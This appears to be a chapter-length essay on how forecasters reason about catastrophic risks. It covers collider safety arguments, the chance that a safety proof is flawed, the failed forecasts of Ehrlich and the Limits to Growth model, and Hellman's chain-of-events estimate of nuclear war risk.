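A forecaster can show that an event is possible by describing a mechanism for it and showing that every condition the mechanism needs is attainable. By the summer of 1945, American physicists had measured how uranium nuclei split and how many neutrons they release, and factories had produced enough bomb-grade uranium. The physicists were so sure of the mechanism that they never tested the uranium bomb before the air force dropped it on Hiroshima. The strangelet mechanism is also described in detail, but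 nobody has shown that any of its four conditions holds.

Showing that something cannot happen is harder than showing that it can, because the argument has to exclude every route to it. The 1946 calculation and the cosmic-ray argument represent two approaches that work best together. The calculation excluded one way for the air to burn. The cosmic-ray argument also covers mechanisms that nobody has thought of, provided that the natural collisions match the artificial ones, but it can only set a low upper limit on the probability, not show that the event is impossible.

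These checks are most useful for technological links, because political links usually pass them easily. For instance, Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol, which shows that governments can abandon emissions targets. The second step of the aircraft scenario can therefore happen, but this precedent is little help in estimating how likely it is.

### Why imagining an event is not enough

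Many people would say they know a disaster is possible because they can picture it. Philosophers have argued about this kind of inference for centuries. In an influential 1993 account, Stephen Yablo proposed that we have reason to think something is possible if we can imagine a world in which it is true. Peter van Inwagen accepts this method but argues that people seldom actually imagine such a world.

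Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, quote van Inwagen's example of transparent iron. Someone may picture a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize and holding up a clear lump, but nothing in the picture makes the lump iron. Van Inwagen says that to imagine transparent iron, one would have to work out its structure in as much detail as a physicist explaining superconductivity. Similarly, a film can show a black hole swallowing Geneva without explaining how the black hole could be stable, neutral and fast-growing.

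According to *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), van Inwagen accepts some modal claims that people infer from facts about how the world is put together, such as that no moon could be made of cheese. He also grants that we know a certain table could have stood two feet to the left.

The best reply on behalf of conceivability uses the table. *Modal epistemology made concrete* argues that van Inwagen's standard would also undermine everyday claims about what is possible. Nobody who imagines the table in another place works out what each of its atoms would be doing. If a rough picture is good enough for the table, van Inwagen needs to explain why it isn't good enough for transparent iron.

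Van Inwagen could answer that people have moved a great many tables and have never seen anything like transparent iron. That seems right, but it means that our judgment rests mostly on experience with similar cases, and the mental picture only reminds us of that experience. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri reject his argument for a different reason, that it assumes possible worlds exist. Even so, they defend a weaker thesis that supports his practical advice about relying on exotic possibilities.

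The reply would be of limited use to a forecaster even if it succeeded. The philosophers are discussing metaphysical possibility, which includes ways the world might have been under different laws of nature. We can perhaps imagine a spacecraft that outruns light, and one may be metaphysically possible, but a forecast that depends on it is still hopeless because the spacecraft would have to be possible under our own laws.

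### Mere possibilities

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for reasoning that goes straight from "this might cause a catastrophe" to "we should not do it". He objects that such arguments can be made against every course of action, including doing nothing, so he suggests looking for an equally good story with the opposite conclusion. For example, the LHC might cause a disaster by some unknown process, but it might also reveal the physics that someone will need to prevent one. If neither story has more support, neither is a reason to act.

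*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies similar reasoning to a dropped pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't end the world, but holding on to it seems just as likely to do so.

The strangelet story initially passes Hansson's test. Physicists had described in some detail how a strangelet might consume the Earth, and nobody had an equally specific story in which running RHIC saved it. The story therefore deserved an investigation, though not yet a ban. Hansson also treats novelty as a reason to take an unsupported possibility more seriously. The cosmic-ray argument is relevant here too, because it shows that collisions new to laboratories may have been happening in nature for a very long time.

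Gregor Betz, a philosopher who has written about climate forecasts, offers a way to sort scenarios when nobody can give them probabilities. Some have been shown to be possible, meaning consistent with everything we know, and others have been shown to be impossible. The rest are undetermined. Betz warns against reporting only the scenarios shown to be possible, since the worst case may be among the undetermined ones.

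Under this scheme, a core melt has been shown to be possible, and a black hole at RHIC under ordinary gravity has been shown to be impossible. Black holes at the LHC became undetermined when theorists proposed extra dimensions, and evidence from dense stars then ruled out the dangerous kind. Kent and the reviewers disagreed about what justified taking the dangerous strangelet out of the undetermined group, and whether the evidence from space was enough without the theory. Alarmed critics mistakenly treat undetermined scenarios as shown to be possible, while dismissive critics assume they are impossible because nobody has shown otherwise.

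### The chance that the argument is wrong

A proof that something cannot happen may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues express this in a formula, where X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. In the paper's example, this is one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes slightly less than one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

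A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that at least one is wrong. The designers of the bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 had every reason to be careful, but they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left a reaction involving one form of lithium out of their calculations.

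The argument that colliders were safe also had a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived, however rare survival is, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They repaired the argument by using the Earth's age. If planets were often destroyed, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their new upper limit on the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

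A second argument lowers the chance that every argument is flawed, as with the successive arguments about black holes. But two arguments can fail from a common cause, as the reactor's safeguards can. Kent noted that the limits from space depend partly on the same theory as the argument they are meant to support.

Of all the numbers in the formula, P(X | not A) is the hardest to estimate. Retraction rates give some idea of how often arguments fail, but there is no similar record of how often the world ends after one does. The answer also depends on what went wrong. A misplaced decimal point in the cosmic-ray rate would leave the Earth as safe as before, while an unknown force might not. With the other figures in the example unchanged, the result depends almost entirely on this guess:

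| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| Zero | About 1 in a billion |

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues thought it overbold, without a substantial argument, to put the chance of disaster below 0.15% if the safety case was flawed. A defender of the collider could reply that most mistakes in a safety argument don't create a danger, and that a disaster would still need a string of unlikely physical conditions. These are reasons to choose a low number, but they don't establish how low. The formula also applies to forecasts of near-certain disaster, including the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. In those cases, allowing for a flawed argument usually lowers the estimate.

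## The Population Bomb and The Limits to Growth: forecasts whose dates have passed

Unlike the collider physicists' risk estimates, which dealt with risks too small for experience ever to check, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich's predictions could be checked within about fifteen years. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* opened by announcing that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Four years later, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Limits to Growth*, in which computer simulations showed the world economy collapsing in the twenty-first century. Ehrlich's dates passed decades ago, while the MIT team's turning point is only now arriving, but critics often treat the two books as one failed prophecy. The computer scientist Ben Recht has compared recent AI forecasts to both.

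### A famine with a date

Ehrlich argued partly from arithmetic. World population was doubling about every 37 years, and after 900 more years at that rate there would be about 100 people for every square yard of the Earth's surface. So growth must stop eventually, either because births fall or because deaths rise. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it gives no reason to expect deaths to rise in the 1970s rather than centuries later.

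Ehrlich based the date of his forecast on recent harvests. Food production in poor countries had lagged behind population since about 1958, and after two bad years food per person worldwide was 2% lower in 1966. He wrote that if the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's", and he thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists. In his prologue, he predicted the famines unconditionally and added that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

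He also quoted an expert, Louis Bean, who put the odds at two to one that India's grain harvest would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. In 1970–71 Indian farmers harvested about 108 million tons.

Ehrlich also offered three scenarios, two of which end in nuclear war. In the one he called cheerful, perhaps half a billion people starve. He described all three as "just possibilities, not predictions" and was sure that none would come true as written, but he added that they showed the kinds of disasters that would occur. His disclaimer therefore covers only details, such as a Chinese-backed coup in Mexico in 1979. He did forecast the famines that appear in all three scenarios, and he left almost no room for being wrong about them.

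Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed millions of people in the 1970s, not the hundreds of millions that *The Population Bomb* predicted. The book also predicted that the death rate would inevitably rise, but by 2023 only 8 in every 1,000 people were dying each year, down from 12 when the book came out, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026).

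The large increase in starvation that Ehrlich predicted did not happen, though some admirers still think events bore him out. World Hunger Education Service's *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* cites more than 300 million young children who have died of malnutrition since the book appeared, or about five million a year. But Ehrlich himself cited one estimate of 3.5 million starvation deaths worldwide in 1968 and another of five million a year among Indian children alone. The 300 million deaths are a continuation of the hunger he could already see, in a population that has since more than doubled.

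In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the price of five metals would rise faster than inflation over the next ten years. The inflation-adjusted price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Both sides of a bet must name the decisive observation in advance, as Popper wanted, but this bet was a noisy test of whether the world was running short of metals. The economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski later calculated that Ehrlich would have won in more than half of the ten-year periods since 1900.

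### How World3 works

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Meadows, Meadows and colleagues described World3, a computer model they had built for the Club of Rome, a group of business people, officials and scientists concerned about long-term problems. The model follows population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100.

Two feedback loops drive growth. People have children who grow up to have more children, and factories make the machines for more factories. Two other loops slow it, because people die and machines wear out. While births outnumber deaths and investment exceeds wear, population and industry both grow exponentially.

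The limits come from the connections between these parts. Industry draws on a fixed stock of resources. As the best deposits run out, companies must put more of their capital into extraction, so they have less to invest. Farms need industry's fertiliser and machinery. Pollution accumulates and, after a delay of years, reduces harvests and shortens lives. Because of such delays, population and industry can grow well beyond what the planet can support before anything slows them. Modellers call this overshoot.

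The book's figures for chromium show why a fixed stock matters so much when use grows exponentially. Wikipedia's *The Limits to Growth* gives known reserves of 775 million tons and annual mining of 1.85 million tons, so the reserves would last 419 years at a constant rate. If a reserve would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows by a fraction r each year, it actually lasts

ln(1 + rs) / r years.

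At the 2.6% growth rate that the MIT team assumed, chromium lasts 95 years. Five times as much chromium would last only 154 years.

In the standard run, the team assumed no major change in the way the world had worked since 1900. Industrial output falls first as resources become scarce. Food and medical services decline with it, and rising deaths eventually reduce the population. The team left the vertical scales off their graphs and kept the time axis vague to show patterns of behaviour rather than exact dates. An article on the environmental site Resilience dates the downturn in industrial output to the mid-2020s and in population to the mid-2030s.

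| Run | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Scarce resources end industrial growth, and population falls later |
| Doubled resources | Twice the starting stock of resources | Industry grows for longer, and pollution brings the collapse |
| Stable population | Births equal deaths after 1975 | Industry still runs through its resources and collapses |
| Stabilised world | Limits on population and industrial growth, plus cleaner and more efficient technology | No collapse by 2100 |

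The third run in *The Limits to Growth* is a good reason to treat the two books separately. Ehrlich called population control the only answer, but in this run the collapse happens even with a stable population, because industrial capital keeps growing.

Twenty years later, Meadows, Meadows and Randers restated their original conclusions in *Beyond the Limits*. If growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, most probably followed by a sudden decline in population and industry. They also thought people could change those trends. The words "most probably" make this a forecast, but a conditional one. It gives collapse a high probability if the trends continue, without estimating how likely they are to continue. The hundred years run until 2072, although *Reason*'s obituary of Ehrlich describes *The Limits to Growth* as projecting imminent economic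 collapse.

### The Sussex critique

*Models of Doom*, a 1973 book by researchers at the University of Sussex, argued that the collapse came from a few pessimistic assumptions rather than from how feedback works in general. Population and industry could grow exponentially in World3, while technology improved only in limited steps. When the Sussex group let the supply of resources and the control of pollution improve by one or two percent a year, the collapse went away. They also objected that the model had no prices, which in a real economy encourage people to look for new deposits or substitutes when a material becomes scarce. Christopher Freeman, a member of the group, summed up the model as "Malthus in, Malthus out", after the economist who warned in 1798 that population would outgrow food.

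The MIT team replied that their critics had offered no rival model and had not described the social and technical changes that would allow growth to continue. They also thought no data could settle the two sides' disagreement about humanity's place in the world.

The Sussex group's more useful contribution was to show which assumption the collapse depended on. But they also had to defend their own assumption of 2% improvement a year, which would multiply the effective supply of resources about sevenfold in a century and require people to discover, pay for and install whatever made that possible. Neither group could establish in 1973 how fast technology would improve over the next hundred years.

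### Fifty years of data

In a 2008 paper, Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, compared three of the original runs with data for 1970 to 2000 on measures including population, food, services, industrial output, resources and pollution. He reported that the standard run fitted best. Another essay on Resilience calls it our misfortune to live in a world so close to that run.

In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) made a more revealing comparison, using a later version of World3 and adding measures of human welfare and ecological footprint. She compared each variable's level and rate of change with the data, and calculated an overall deviation. Her four scenarios ranged from a temporary dip to the collapse of society (Herrington, 2022, *The Limits to Growth model*). The scenarios with doubled resources and with rapid technological progress fitted best. Growth halts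 within about a decade in both, but only the first ends in collapse. The stabilised world fitted worst, though even there the differences were rarely large.

The scenarios barely differ until their turning points, so the data could not distinguish a future that collapses from one that declines gently. The likelihood ratio between the two was close to 1, which makes the record poor evidence for a collapse. The record does count against the expectation that growth would stop in the 1980s, and it suggests that the world has not followed the stabilised path.

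The variables that matter most for the collapse in World3 are also the hardest to observe. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) note that researchers can compare the model's growth variables with public data, but cannot easily do the same for nonrenewable resources or persistent pollution. Nobody knows the total stock of usable minerals, which largely determines when industry begins to decline in the model.

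*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel 2023), the newest recalibration, repeatedly adjusted the model's parameters to match the data better. The largest relative changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution does harm and the time needed to develop urban land. Most variables now peak higher and a few years later, and the collapse still comes within the next decade. Because Nebel's team chose the parameters to fit the data, a close fit is not an independent test of the model. The result does show that the model still produces a collapse after some reasonable changes to its parameters. But the Sussex group objected to how the model treats technology, and new values for capital lifetimes or pollution delays don't address that objection.

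The model can now be tested better than before, because this is the first period in which its forecasts differ visibly from those of its critics. The Seneca Effect's *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* notes that the recalibrated model implied a marked slump in the world economy by 2025 at the latest, and that motor vehicle production has not followed the model's curve for industrial output. Vehicles are only one product, and a slump could arrive late. But we would learn more from a few more years of ordinary growth than we did from the previous fifty years.

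### Did the warning prevent the famine?

A failed forecast is sometimes defended on the grounds that the warning helped prevent the disaster. Population Connection, a campaign group that Ehrlich helped to found, recalls his argument that he issued the 1968 warnings to prevent horrific outcomes. This defence can be sound. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments cited that research when they agreed to restrict the gases in 1987, and the amount in the air later began to fall. Anyone who credits a warning with averting a disaster needs similar evidence that people acted because of the warning, that their action removed the cause, and that the disaster would probably have happened otherwise.

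The usual explanation for why the predicted famines did not happen is the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice together with irrigation and fertiliser. It started too early for Ehrlich's book to have caused it. Plant breeders had begun the wheat work in Mexico in the 1940s, and Ehrlich reported that farmers had sown an estimated 16 million acres with the new grains in the 1967–68 season. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* adds that Indian farmers had learned to grow three times as much wheat on the same land by the time he was appearing on American television.

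For the same reason, Population Connection's description of the boost in yields as unforeseeable is hard to accept. Ehrlich called the new grains the most promising way to reduce the coming famines, and quoted an American official who hoped they would cause an agricultural revolution in Asia. But he thought it wiser to plan on the pessimists' figures.

A weaker version of the defence is more plausible. Earlier fears about population and hunger helped persuade American foundations and governments to pay for the plant breeding, so alarm in general may have saved many lives. That would be to the credit of the people who raised it in the 1940s and 1950s, but it doesn't vindicate Ehrlich's forecast that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs". Because he said no response could prevent those deaths, the response can't be used to excuse his forecast's failure. The MIT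 team can still use that explanation, because their forecast applied only if the trends continued.

The remedy Ehrlich wanted did not save India either. The government ran a harsh sterilisation campaign in the 1970s, with quotas and poor medical oversight, yet the population grew from 548 million in 1971 to 683 million in 1981, and the country did not run out of food. The campaign also shows that compulsion, which Ehrlich had recommended if voluntary methods failed, does harm whether or not a famine is coming. That undermines the last chapter of his book, where he borrowed Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God in case God exists. Ehrlich wrote that if he was wrong about the famines, people would still end up better fed and happier.

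### Moving the date

Forecasters can also keep predicting the same disaster but change its date. The best-known account of this is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who expected a great flood in December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. As The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* recounts, the psychologists reported that the failed prediction made the believers more fervent. The book became a classic illustration of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with the facts.

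The story may be largely wrong. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used archival records to argue that Martin recanted, her group dissolved and its members stopped trying to win converts. Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered with the group they were observing. But Martin did not give up prophecy for good. Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* opens with a message dated 1985, under the psychologists' pseudonym for her, in which she still warns of raging fires and floods.

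Believers may also "spiritualise" a failed prophecy, the response in Melton's title, by deciding that it came true where nobody could see. After Christ failed to return in October 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller concluded that the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven. This protects the belief better than setting a new date, which can also fail. Festinger's study is now weak evidence that people usually respond to failure with more conviction, and in any case a believer's psychology doesn't show whether a particular revision is justified.

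A better test is whether forecasters become less confident when a predicted date passes. Suppose that in 1969 a forecaster put the chance of a worldwide famine at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the famine was coming, she gave it a 60% chance of starting in the 1970s, 30% in the 1980s and 10% later. The 1970s then pass without a famine. This had a 40% chance if the famine was still coming and a 100% chance if it never was, so her odds fall to 1.6 to 1, or 62%. After the 1980s also pass without one, the probability is 29%. She can honestly move the date in 1980, but she has to become less confident that the famine will come at all. The same applies to AI forecasters who push back their timelines after a predicted date has passed.

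Ehrlich moved his date at least twice. In a 1967 article quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), he expected the famines between 1970 and 1985. The 1968 prologue put them in the 1970s, and the 1971 revised edition put them in the 1970s and 1980s. He made the second change before any deadline had passed, and he had some new evidence, since he now accepted that the Green Revolution might delay famine by a decade or two. So he was not yet rescuing a failed prediction. But he remained just as certain of the outcome, and he removed the experts' gloomy forecasts for India without telling readers how those forecasts were turning out.

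Nebel's team did better by publishing their method and showing which parameters they had changed. Their forecast would be easier to judge if they also named a year after which continued industrial growth would persuade them the model is wrong.

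## Nuclear war by escalation: estimating political steps

Eight decades without a nuclear war are little help in estimating how likely one is, whereas a few more years of economic data will test the collapse that World3 projects. No country has ever used nuclear weapons against another that could retaliate with its own. The steps towards such a war are government decisions, often made in secret, and leaders who have studied the last crisis may behave differently in the next. Anyone who wants to estimate the probability of war has to break the path to it into a chain of events, as Rasmussen's team did for reactor accidents, but with far fewer records.

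In 2008, Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, tried to estimate the probability of the political steps that could lead to nuclear war. He had looked for an earlier estimate of how often nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, could be expected to fail, but found none. He thought it odd that people rejected changes to nuclear policy as too risky when nobody knew the risk of the existing policy.

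### From a quarrel over Cuba to full-scale war

Hellman considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba, like the one in October 1962 after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles on the island. He explains his four links in a Stanford University handout for students, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

| Link | Low value | High value | Evidence |
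|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | 6% a year | Three such events in 50 years |
| It becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | 10% | 50% | Statements by people involved in 1962, and Soviet archives |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% | 50% | Hellman's judgment |
| All four | 0.02% a year | 0.5% a year | |

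Multiplying the low values gives an annual risk of 1 in 5,000, and multiplying the high values gives 1 in 200. If the rate stayed constant, the risk over a century would be 2% or 39%. The high annual estimate is 25 times the low one because Hellman gave each of the last two links a fivefold range and treated the other two as fixed.

He called the result a lower bound because it leaves out wars that start in other ways. That is right only if his figures for the Cuban path are not too high. The possibility of a war over Taiwan or Korea adds to the total risk, but it does not correct an overestimate of the risk from Cuba.

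### One crisis in fifty years

The first of Hellman's three events was the American decision to put missiles in Turkey, which led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The second was President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, which would have broken one of the concessions that ended the crisis. The third was the later American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe.

If another historian counted ten such events in 50 years, the yearly rate would be 20% and the chance that each became a crisis would be 1 in 10, so the product would still be 2% a year. The first two links together rest only on the observation that there was one Cuban crisis in 50 years.

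One crisis in 50 years is compatible with many annual rates. A rate of 0.5% would give a 22% chance of at least one crisis in that time, and a rate of 7% would give a 14% chance of no more than one. Hellman said a case could be made for anything from 1% to 4%. Using 0.5% and 7% instead of his 2% gives a final range of 0.005% to about 1.8% a year. The links that look best supported in the table are therefore more uncertain than either of the two guesses below them.

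Hellman also had to decide whether 1962 was still a good guide. Governments might have learned from the crisis, but he thought the two later events showed that they had not learned enough, and he treated these considerations as cancelling out. In a later Stanford University paper, he accepts that the risk has varied greatly, with a peak in 1962, but still uses a constant yearly rate because nobody can tell when the next dangerous period will come.

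A forecaster could get a larger sample by counting every confrontation between nuclear powers, including those over Berlin in 1961 and the Middle East in 1973. But most of these were milder than the Cuban crisis. The longer list raises the estimated rate of crises but lowers the average chance that a crisis turns nuclear, so multiplying the higher rate by the odds from the worst crisis would exaggerate the risk.

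### Whether a leader would use the weapons

For the third link, Hellman relied on the judgments of people who had been directly involved. President Kennedy put the chance of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, thought it was about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

These statements support a range of 1% to 50%, but Hellman raised the lower end to 10%. He argued that the optimists had not known how dangerous the situation was. American destroyer crews had forced two Soviet submarines to the surface without knowing that each carried a nuclear torpedo. Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons, but several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to invade and gave little thought to that possibility.

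That is a good reason to discount Bundy's figure, but Hellman applied it only to raise the estimate. The same archives show that Soviet leaders considered letting their commander in Cuba use those weapons against a landing, then ordered him not to use any. Kennedy's advisers didn't know about this restraint either. Restoring Bundy's 1% lowers the bottom of the final range to 0.002% a year.

It is also unclear which event Kennedy was estimating. If he meant full-scale nuclear war, his odds already cover the fourth link, and Hellman's extra factor of 10% to 50% makes the result too low. Without that factor, the range would be 0.2% to 1% a year. Hellman noticed this but kept the factor to avoid being called alarmist, which is a poor reason for choosing a probability.

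Later crises have added a little evidence. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) reports that in 2022 American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Ukrainian troops never got that far, so the estimate was never tested. In 2025 India and Pakistan fought the first large-scale air, missile and drone battle between nuclear-armed states, and neither used a nuclear weapon. As with the Istanbul forecasts, one such outcome barely helps distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk.

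### After the first explosion

There are no cases of the fourth link, so forecasters look at what governments say they would do. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes how the stated policies of India and Pakistan could lead to disaster. Pakistan threatens to stop an invasion with small nuclear weapons, and India threatens to answer any use of nuclear weapons with full strategic strikes. If both did as they say, the chance of escalation would be close to 100%. But governments make such threats hoping never to carry them out, so the threats are weak evidence of what a leader would do after the first explosion.

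War games are another source of evidence. They can reveal routes to escalation that planners had missed, which helps show what could happen. They are less useful for estimating how often it would happen, because the organisers choose the starting crisis and the players know that nobody will die. The committee recommends such games for exploring how new technologies might cause escalation, but notes that they cannot fully represent how leaders decide.

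Some forecasters start from ignorance and divide the probability equally among the possible outcomes. In an online discussion of the war in Ukraine, two commenters who sign as Peter and Josh showed how much the result depends on which outcomes are listed. If the only options are "the war stays limited" and "full-scale nuclear war", each gets 50%. If the first option is split into five (a single accident, or containment to one battlefield, one region, Ukraine, or Ukraine and its neighbours), the chance of full-scale war falls to 17% without any new evidence about the war. Hellman's range of 10% to 50% includes both figures, which is probably the strongest point in its favour.

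### Near misses: danger or working safeguards?

On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. The same day, another U-2 got lost and flew into Soviet airspace, where fighters tried to intercept it. American destroyers also dropped small depth charges to get a Soviet submarine to surface. The submarine's captain thought a war might have started and talked of sinking the ships, until others on board calmed him down.

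Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* gives the argument for treating these as close calls from which analysts can infer the risk that deterrence will fail. Hellman thought they might justify higher values for his last two links. But none of them led to a nuclear explosion, so they could equally show that many things have to go wrong before a war starts.

Both sides can appeal to the same equation:

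yearly risk = dangerous incidents per year × chance that one incident leads to war

When historians find another near miss in the archives, the estimated rate of incidents goes up, but the estimated chance that an incident leads to war goes down, because this one did not. Suppose a historian knows of five incidents in 60 years. Laplace's rule, a rough method for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened, gives 1 in n + 2 for the next trial after n trials. Five incidents give a chance of 1 in 7 each and a yearly risk of 1.2%. If the historian finds 15 more, the chance per incident drops to 1 in 22, and the yearly risk rises only to 1.5%. The rule is too crude for either percentage to mean much, but the comparison shows that a longer list of near misses is not, by itself, much evidence of greater danger.

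Asking what stopped each incident from escalating is more informative. On the submarine, the last safeguard was a conversation between officers. In Cuba, Soviet crews had standing orders not to fire on American aircraft without permission from their commander, General Pliyev, but his deputies could not reach him in time and gave the order themselves. After that safeguard failed, the next was Kennedy, who did not retaliate although several advisers urged him to.

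Pliyev's deputies made a crisis worse by breaking the rules, but disobedience may also have prevented one. In a later incident that Hellman lists in another Stanford University paper, the British general Mike Jackson refused an order from his American superior, Wesley Clark, and told him, "I'm not going to start World War Three for you." Nobody can measure how often an officer will refuse an order the way an engineer can test a valve thousands of times. The safeguards may also fail together, since everyone in a crisis is tired and frightened at the same time.

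Ward Wilson, who writes about nuclear weapons, argued on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013) that scholars should examine such crises as carefully as investigators examine air crashes. This would help show which safeguards are weak, but it would not produce a failure rate like the one for airliners, because airlines make millions of flights a year and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a single case.

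The near misses show that the early steps towards nuclear war happen and that formal controls sometimes fail. But they barely narrow the gap between Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates of the chance of war in 1962.

### What the National Academies concluded

In a law for the 2020 fiscal year, Congress told the Defense Department to commission a study of how analysts assess the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, appointed a committee to judge the methods. The committee did not estimate the risk itself.

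The committee identified seven overlapping kinds of route to nuclear war, and did not regard the list as complete:

- **Preventive:** a state attacks before a rival becomes more dangerous.
- **Preemptive:** a state expects an attack and strikes first.
- **Escalatory:** a smaller conflict grows.
- **Catalytic:** a third party draws others in.
- **Accidental:** a weapon is launched or explodes by mistake.
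- **Unauthorised:** somebody acts without permission.
- **Misinformed:** leaders act on false information.

Hellman's chain covers mainly the escalatory route, though the submarine and the U-2 show how other kinds can enter it.

According to a National Academies committee, there is little direct evidence about how likely nuclear war is, and analysts often have only expert opinion to go on. The committee also explained that methods that work for earthquakes work less well for nuclear war, because a government that reduces its own weaknesses may change what its enemies do, whereas preparing for an earthquake does not change its probability. Experts disagree about whether missile defences raise or lower the risk. In the committee's view, a single figure for the overall risk "may have little or no policy relevance".

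The committee was more positive about narrower uses of risk analysis. Analysts can lay out the possible routes to nuclear war, expose hidden assumptions, find the missing evidence and compare options. Knowing which of two measures reduces the risk more may help decision makers more than an estimate of the total risk. This seems right for most decisions, though relative estimates also depend on links that nobody has tested. Hellman's question still matters, because someone deciding how much to spend on preventing nuclear war needs to know roughly whether the risk is one in 200 or one in 50,000 a year.

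The committee's second report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), found few government attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. One exception was a tool at Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. Analysts update it daily to assess the risk that deterrence will fail, and officers briefed the president on its results at least twice early in the Ukraine war. The tool is qualitative, and its rules exclude accidental launches and minor conflicts, so it leaves out several of the events that mattered in 1962.

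### What experts and forecasters expect

The largest survey of nuclear experts' forecasts, which is also the most recent large one, ran from March to August 2024. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, to estimate the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires.

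The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. A separate sample of the American public gave 10%. Spread evenly over the years to 2045, the experts' figure is about 0.25% a year and the superforecasters' about 0.05%, so both fall within Hellman's range. This supports his range less than it appears to, because the survey asked about a different event, which includes a war between India and Pakistan, and the participants were drawing on the same history as Hellman.

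Williams and colleagues also asked about individual links. The median expert put the chance of a violent conflict between Russia and NATO by 2030 at 5%, the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 25%, and the chance that Iran acquires nuclear weapons at 25%. The median participant thought a Russia–NATO conflict would triple the risk of catastrophe, which would raise an expert's 5% estimate to 15%. Hellman's last two links together imply a 1% to 25% chance that a major crisis ends in full-scale war.

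Readers can check these three forecasts in 2030 and a few others in 2026. The results may show whether the experts or the superforecasters are better at judging the early steps, but not who is right about the step from a conflict to 10 million deaths. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly by forecasting one to six months ahead, so their record is only modest evidence that their forecasts for 2045 are accurate. The participants also included very few people from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of these wars might begin.

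Earlier surveys give some reason for caution about expert estimates. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 security specialists about the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. Their median answer was 20%, and no attack came, which slightly favours lower estimates.

### Why few people call this theology

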